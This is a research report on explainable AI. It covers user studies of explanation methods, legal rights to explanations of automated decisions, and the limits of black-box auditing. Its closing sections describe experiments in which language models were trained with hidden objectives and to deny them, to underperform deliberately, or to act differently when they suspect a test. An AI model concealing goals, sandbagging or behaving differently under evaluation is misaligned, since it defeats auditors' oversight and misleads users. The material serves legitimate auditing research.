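Early experiments often made it too easy to predict the model's output. In some, participants saw an explanation of the output they had to predict, and a LIME explanation includes an estimate of that output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, kept the explained cases separate from the test cases. They also measured how well participants predicted without explanations, and required them to answer every question. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so participants could not succeed at predicting its output just by knowing the correct answer.

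The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted how a model would classify film reviews (as positive or negative) or people's incomes (as above or below $50,000), first without explanations and then with them. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Besides LIME and anchors, the study covered a prototype method, which shows the most similar known case, and a decision boundary method, which shows a series of edits that reverses the output. A composite method combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and the average rating:

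| Method | Reviews: change | Reviews: rating | Incomes: change | Incomes: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant, with a margin of error of 8.8 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, prototypes also made participants 9.5 points better at predicting the output for an altered case. They made twenty comparisons in all, and about one in twenty would look this strong by luck. The margins of error were wide, so some of the other methods may have helped too.

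Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They gave the composite method the second-highest rating on the income data, where it raised their accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that participants who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output for the altered case correctly.

Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier success with anchors, but the students in their study could decline to answer and usually did, so the weak result for anchors does not necessarily contradict theirs. In one of Hase and Bansal's cases, the anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet", and participants had to predict the output after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary". The anchor no longer applied, so it gave them no information about the new output.

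### Counterfactuals compared with causes

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested counterfactuals on 127 people using a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person had eaten. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also saw counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another also saw causes, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group saw only the answer, such as "John is over the limit". All three groups then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

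| | Counterfactual | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction score | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust score | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions significantly better than the control group, but the gain was fewer than two extra correct answers out of 40. The difference in accuracy between counterfactual and causal explanations was not significant.

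The groups differed more in satisfaction and trust. Counterfactual explanations scored higher than causal ones by 0.76 standard deviations (*d*) on satisfaction and 0.88 on trust, which are large effects. But they did not score significantly higher than the bare statement of the result on either measure, so much of the gap may reflect a dislike of the causal explanations. A causal explanation such as "because he drank 4 units" repeats a figure the participant can already see, whereas the counterfactual adds a new one.

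Participants were also better at judging cases by gender or by whether the person had eaten than by weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. With practice they improved on the first two features but not on the others, whichever explanation they saw. People might therefore learn more from "if your credit rating had been good instead of bad" than from a change of a few points in a score, but methods for generating counterfactuals generally treat categorical and numerical features alike.

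### People and language-model judges

Language models' explanations of their own answers have produced a similar gap between how people feel and how they perform. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The participants then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without seeing its explanation and then with it.

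With the explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so the true effect could be zero.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. One reason for the larger gains may be that the judges could decline to predict, while people always had to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one set of questions. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that unanswered questions counted as errors. An explanation could then raise the score just by making the judge more likely to answer. The judges' averages also include explanations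 by two other models.

On the questions that people answered, the judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two random guessers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that machine judges can also do well without using the explanations, because they can solve the underlying task themselves. Large gains for a machine judge are therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

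The participants' notes show that explanations tended to help when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. But in one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

### Learning to make better choices

Counterfactuals have done better in tests where people use them to improve their own choices. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduced a game called the Alien Zoo, in which players feed a pack of aliens a mixture of five plants, and the pack grows or shrinks depending on how good the mixture is. Players did not know that growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the mixture also had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant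 5.

The game lasted 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw counterfactuals showing what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, which changed the player's choice as little as possible. The other saw counterfactuals taken from the model's training data, a common way to make them plausible. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to help more.

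The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 74, after excluding those who failed checks for attention and effort. The group with the closest counterfactuals did better, with a *d* of 0.69 in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. These figures may exaggerate how much more that group had learned, because each round multiplies the pack left by the previous one and so enlarges a small early advantage. Averaged over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not significant.

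The two groups rated their explanations about equally, and the more successful group was no better at naming the plants that mattered. Its players had apparently learned to choose better without being able to state the rule.

The result doesn't settle whether loan applicants should get the closest counterfactuals. Kuhl and colleagues point out that newcomers to an imaginary world have no sense of what is plausible there, so they could not benefit from realistic examples. Players could also change any plant freely, while an applicant may find the closest change impossible to make.

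Whether a counterfactual helps may also depend on the person's goal. In an AIhub interview, *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl describes an experiment in which counterfactuals that showed people how to do better improved their performance. She suggests that these counterfactuals motivated people because they matched the goal of the task.

*Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* (Celar, 2023), a thesis on explainable AI (XAI) that Byrne supervised, reports four experiments with 731 participants. When participants had to make their own decisions about driving after drinking or handling chemicals, they decided more accurately after seeing counterfactuals than after seeing causes. This advantage disappeared when they only predicted the app's decisions, which agrees with the 2022 experiment. It also disappeared when the app's decisions were wrong.

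### What explanations add to the model's advice

In many workplaces, people see a model's recommendation before they decide. An explanation then has to improve on the recommendation itself, which may already be useful. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where people chose between fixed options. The effect sizes are on the same scale as *d*:

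| Comparison | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's advice with explanation, against no help | 0.52 |
| Model's advice with explanation, against advice alone | 0.09 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

The first comparison involved 4,589 participants and the second 7,706. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice. An effect of 0.09 is less than one percentage point on a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the effect was not significantly different from zero.

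Counterfactuals had an average effect of −0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.26 to 0.21. Lists of important features had an effect of 0.11, and similar examples 0.07, but the differences between the three types of explanation were not significant.

The studies Haag combined asked people to do something different from the Alien Zoo study, so the results may not conflict. Haag left out studies that gave explanations only after a task, to help people with later tasks. Alien Zoo players used their feedback this way over many rounds and had no recommendation to follow. In the studies Haag combined, participants could often score well by accepting the model's answer and ignoring the explanation.

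Haag suggests that results also vary because an explanation has to suit the task. In a quick classification task, thinking through a hypothetical alternative takes effort and may not help. In one investment task, explanations did harm by leading people to give some facts too much weight. Most of the variation, however, came from five unusual results out of 68. Removing them left the average effect at 0.10.

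### Relying on the model when it is wrong

Average accuracy can hide a change in how people use a model. Suppose a loan officer judges each application, sees the recommendation of the lender's model, and then makes a final decision. The officer and the model disagree on 30 applications, and the model is right on 18 of them and the officer on 12.

| | Switches when the model is right | Switches when the model is wrong | Correct final decisions |
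|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 9 of 18 | 3 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| With explanations | 17 of 18 | 11 of 12 | 18 of 30 |

The explanations have more than doubled how often the officer accepts the model's advice, but have not improved the decisions. The officer now over-relies on the model, accepting nearly all of its mistakes. An explanation that led to warranted reliance would lead the officer to switch to the model's advice more often only when the model is right.

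*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that participants who trusted an AI system more switched to its advice more often, including when they should have. But they were also less likely to keep their own correct answers when the system was wrong. Participants who felt they understood the system better, and found its explanations more useful, tended to over-rely on it. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the feeling of understanding caused the over-reliance.

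Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works, even though many studies use it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, so explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which cannot show whether the system deserved it.

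### Why an unhelpful explanation can feel helpful

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the causes of familiar things, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations of a model can produce the same illusion. They cite a study of a simulated app for people with diabetes, in which participants who saw rules contrasting two outcomes felt they understood the app better. But they predicted its advice no better than people who saw no explanations, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

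An explanation can also satisfy someone by answering their question, even if it leaves out what they would need to predict other decisions. An applicant refused a loan who learns that savings of 30 would have been enough may feel they understand how the lender decides. They can correct this impression only by trying to predict another decision and finding out the result.

### Mistaking the model for the world

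Even someone who understands a correct counterfactual may draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw counterfactuals for nine facts about him. One was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

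Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each change for raising Tom's salary. The group that saw counterfactuals gave higher ratings than the other two groups. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. It did not appear for a higher degree or a change of sector, perhaps because most people already thought these would help.

The counterfactuals did not significantly change how well participants thought each fact predicted salary. Participants seem to have mistaken a pattern in the data for a cause. An office plant might change the system's prediction because well-paid people are more likely to own one, but buying a plant would not get Tom a raise.

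The risk depends on what the person wants to change. A loan applicant wants a different decision from the lender, so a counterfactual about the lender's program is relevant. Acting on it may still have side effects that the program's answers don't show. The applicant could also wrongly conclude that the same change would make them more likely to repay. That mistake was impossible in the Alien Zoo, because the model that produced the counterfactuals also determined how fast the pack grew. This may be another reason why counterfactuals helped there.

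A warning can reduce the error. In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn told some participants that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not show what causes a higher salary. Participants who saw both the counterfactuals and this warning gave lower ratings than those who saw only the counterfactuals, and about the same ratings as those who saw only the prediction. The warning appeared on a separate page, and participants saw a reminder before they answered, so a single line at the bottom of a refusal letter might have less effect.

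## When explanation from outside is enough

Whether people need to see inside a model depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant contesting a refusal needs true statements about one decision, and querying the model can often supply them. An auditor who has to rule out dangerous behaviour needs to know how the model behaves on inputs nobody has tried, and queries are much weaker evidence about those.

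### Contesting a decision

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and argued that anything more was a trade secret. The score it reported to her showed very good credit, so its explanation could not account for the refusal.

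Her case led to the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and the Court held that it does. People can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (paragraph 58).

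An expert appointed by an Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The EU Court ruled that a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). But the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far the result would have changed with different data (paragraph 62).

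This is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell the refused applicant, "We would have approved your application if your savings had been 30, or if your income had been 40 and your debt 10." A letter that mentioned only savings might not be enough, because people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used (paragraph 61). As the law-school example showed, a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged does not prove that the feature had no effect on the decision.

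The words "actually applied" make fidelity a legal matter. If the lender based its letters on a surrogate, some applicants would receive reasons for a decision the lender did not make. The explanation CK received appears to have had this fault, and the EU Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it reached the result it actually used (paragraph 65).

It is less clear whether the law requires more than fidelity. Read strictly, "procedure" might mean the steps that produced the decision, which nobody can confirm from outside. Paragraph 62 suggests a looser reading. Two lenders could truthfully send the same letter about what decision different data would have produced, even if one checks savings first and the other checks income first.

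CK could not query the model, and the Austrian court worried that companies could give people false information. The EU Court's answer on trade secrets may help. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to show it to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. If the authority could also query the model, it could test any counterfactual in the company's letter.

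### Other rights to reasons

The GDPR right does not cover decisions in which a person plays a real part, although the EU Court held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further by covering decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, whether or not a person is involved. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), but only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

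The trade association Leaseurope points out that systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, but refused applicants probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. It does list the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which will not apply to credit assessment until 2 December 2027. A working paper by the Council of the EU on the proposed delay concluded that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

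Some applicants may have to wait longer. Under the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. A private lender that keeps its old system could therefore remain outside Article 86 indefinitely, though the GDPR would still apply.

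In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary also requires fidelity, in that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can give a reason as brief as "length of residence".

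The commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 5 for savings:

| | Income | Savings | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 5 | |
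| Average of those who only just passed | 14 | 7 | Income (4 points below, against 2) |
| Average of all applicants | 15 | 12 | Savings (7 points below, against 5) |

The two methods use different baselines and produce different reasons for the same refusal. Neither would show what change would have been enough for approval. A US notice can therefore be lawful and accurate but give an applicant less useful advice than a counterfactual would.

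### Using a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should avoid the problem altogether by using interpretable models. If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, she reasons, nobody would need the original. Any simpler surrogate must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in one case in ten, a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

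Her example of the danger is ProPublica's study of COMPAS. The journalists fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after they allowed for age and criminal history, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use age in a way that their model could not represent. Race could then have appeared to matter because it was correlated with the part of the age effect that the model missed. (This objection does not affect ProPublica's separate finding about error rates.)

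Rudin also disputes the assumption that a more accurate model has to be harder to read. She reports that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tables of data with meaningful features, once analysts have prepared the data carefully. A method called CORELS produced a short list of rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. A defendant could check every fact the rules use, whereas COMPAS can draw on more than a hundred, and a typing error in any of them could go unnoticed.

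She suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. This is a good rule for the lender, whose three conditions fit in one sentence. It would also apply if the lender had trained a neural network that did no better than those conditions.

The philosopher Will Fleisher argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that an explanation can be false in places and still give people understanding. Like Mittelstadt and colleagues, he compares surrogates to scientific models, which can distort some facts to make others easier to grasp. This answers the claim that a surrogate can never explain anything, but it does not help a person whose own case is distorted. An engineer looking for general patterns can tolerate such errors much more easily than a defendant can.

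The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often rely on treatments whose mechanisms they do not understand, and that careful testing of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation. Rudin would agree that a more accurate black box can be worth using, but she thinks people assume far too readily that black boxes are more accurate. Under her rule, an organisation can settle the question only by trying to build a readable model. The attempt is more likely to fail on complex tasks, where Vidal and Ferry found that single decision trees are rarely competitive.

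A readable model also doesn't guarantee that the people who use it will make better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

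No readable model can replace a large language model at writing letters or holding a conversation, but an organisation may be able to keep the language model out of the decision. The lender could approve or refuse the loan using its three conditions, and have a language model write only the letter. The applicant would then need an explanation of the conditions, not of the language model.

### What random queries can rule out

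A safety auditor often cannot choose a simpler model, and has to judge the one that a company intends to release. Suppose the auditor sends it 10,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no dangerous response. If the true failure rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000.

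The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For *n* queries without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so it would take about three million queries to show that the rate is below one in a million. A limit of 3 in 10,000 still allows up to 300 failures a day in a service that answers a million similar requests daily. The limit holds only if the auditor recognises every failure, and it doubles if the auditor's checks catch only half of them.

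The calculation applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose the lender's program refuses everyone from one village, where one in 100,000 applicants lives. A random sample of 10,000 applications has about a 90% chance of containing nobody from that village, so the auditor would probably find no sign of the rule. The calculation would still be correct, because the true failure rate across all applicants is well below the limit, but it wouldn't help the villagers.

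*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* points out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Here the assumption is that future requests will resemble the sample, but attackers deliberately choose requests that don't. Some of the most effective attacks are strings of apparent nonsense, which a random sample of ordinary requests would almost never include.

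Auditors can also look for failures deliberately. An auditor who suspects the village rule can find it with two queries, by changing only the address on an application that the lender approves. Targeted search is much better at finding faults than random sampling. But if the search finds nothing, the auditor cannot use the formula above, because the queries were not a random sample. The result then depends on how well the auditor guessed where to look.

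### The case for access to internals

Access to a model's internals could give auditors evidence that does not depend on trying the right input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* gives the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect examples of conversations in which the model doesn't do this, but access to activations lets the auditor test whether the user's politics can be worked out from the model's internal state. The model would need that information to adapt its answers, so failing to find it would be stronger evidence against flattery, although it would not prove that the information is absent.

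The paper gives several other reasons for wanting more than query access. An auditor who can calculate gradients can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. One who can train the model further can check whether it still has dangerous abilities that its developer tried to remove. One who can examine the system's parts separately can tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, which also matters to an engineer fixing a fault. Training data and internal test results can show an auditor where to look. A company that knows which queries an auditor will use could train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying problem.

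Companies may resist giving auditors greater access because it makes it easier for models and trade secrets to leak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the lower risk of leaks as an advantage of query access. But companies could let auditors test a model's internals through a restricted interface or on site, without letting them copy the model. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already work under comparable arrangements.

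### Auditing experiments

Researchers have tested how much access to a model helps by hiding a behaviour in it and asking investigators to find it. In the first such experiment, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. The fourth team, which failed, had only query access. The successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so the experiment cannot show how much of their success came from the internals.

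In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing sources about AI safety. They trained the models not to admit to them. An investigator model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. They ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

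| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with help | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's turn, with help | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with help | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three, without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Raw text completion has the model continue a plain text outside the usual chat format. In the next method, the model writes what a user might say. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. "With help" means that another model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results. Honesty steering changes the target's activations and is meant to make it more honest.

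The three best tools in the table did better overall than any tool that used internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. This fits the CHIVE result, where tools that read activations did not improve predictions about prompt edits.

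A tool can make an investigator worse by producing false leads. Honesty steering often made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false reports. At other times, the investigator had the right clue but missed its meaning. For example, one model tended to write code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

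Internal tools helped in some cases. On one set of models that were biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two tools that helped without using internals reached 15. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. The key step was having the model write the user's side of the conversation, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

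These results do not show that ordinary query access is enough. Sheshadri and colleagues call text completion and prefilling "black-box" tools because they do not read the model's internals, but using them requires control over the input that commercial interfaces often don't allow. Without the extra prompts, the same three tools were no better than chat alone, so part of their lead over the internal tools may come from those prompts rather than the kind of access. A more capable investigator might also make better use of all the tools.

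More importantly, every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment does not measure how often an investigator can correctly conclude that a model has none. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know this, and a success rate of 58% on models with known faults would be a poor basis for declaring another model safe. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find than faults that develop in ordinary training.

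Queries can also fail to distinguish a weak model from a strong one imitating it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was insufficient in an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which some models deliberately performed below their ability. If the imitation is good enough, both models give the same answers on the test, so comparing those answers could not tell the models apart, as with the lender's possible programs.

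### Causes that no clean edit isolates

An auditor who can see a behaviour may still be unable to test its cause by editing the prompt. Renaming "max" in a piece of code changed little except the suspected cause. But suppose a model refuses a harmful request because it internally represents the request as a likely test, and its output never mentions this. The auditor cannot delete this cause, because it isn't in the prompt.

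The auditor can only edit features of the prompt that might have led the model to identify it as a possible test, such as an invented company name or an unusually neat moral dilemma. If several of these features are each enough on their own, removing one will change nothing, just as cutting the comparison applicant's savings alone did not reverse the approval. Removing all of them would require rewriting much of the prompt. If the model then complied, the auditor would not know whether it had stopped identifying the prompt as a possible test or was responding to some other difference between the two prompts.

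The other methods in this report have similar trouble. Resampling can remove a written remark about being tested, but not a suspicion that the model never expresses. Asking the model whether it suspects a test isn't conclusive either, since it may treat the question as part of a test. An auditor could compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar requests from real users. A large difference would be an important warning, but wouldn't prove that suspicion caused it.

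Someone with access to a model's internals can try to directly change its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in a particular style only when it thought it was being tested. Adding a fixed pattern to its activations made it behave as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was being tested. They had trained this behaviour into the model, so they knew what correct steering should achieve.

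An auditor of a real model would not have that advantage. Steering can change more than its target, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* show. If a model becomes more compliant after steering, it may have lost its suspicion, or the steering may have weakened its tendency to refuse. To tell these apart, the auditor could steer the model in the same way while giving it requests that it normally refuses for reasons unrelated to testing. If those refusals also disappear, the experiment has not isolated the suspicion.
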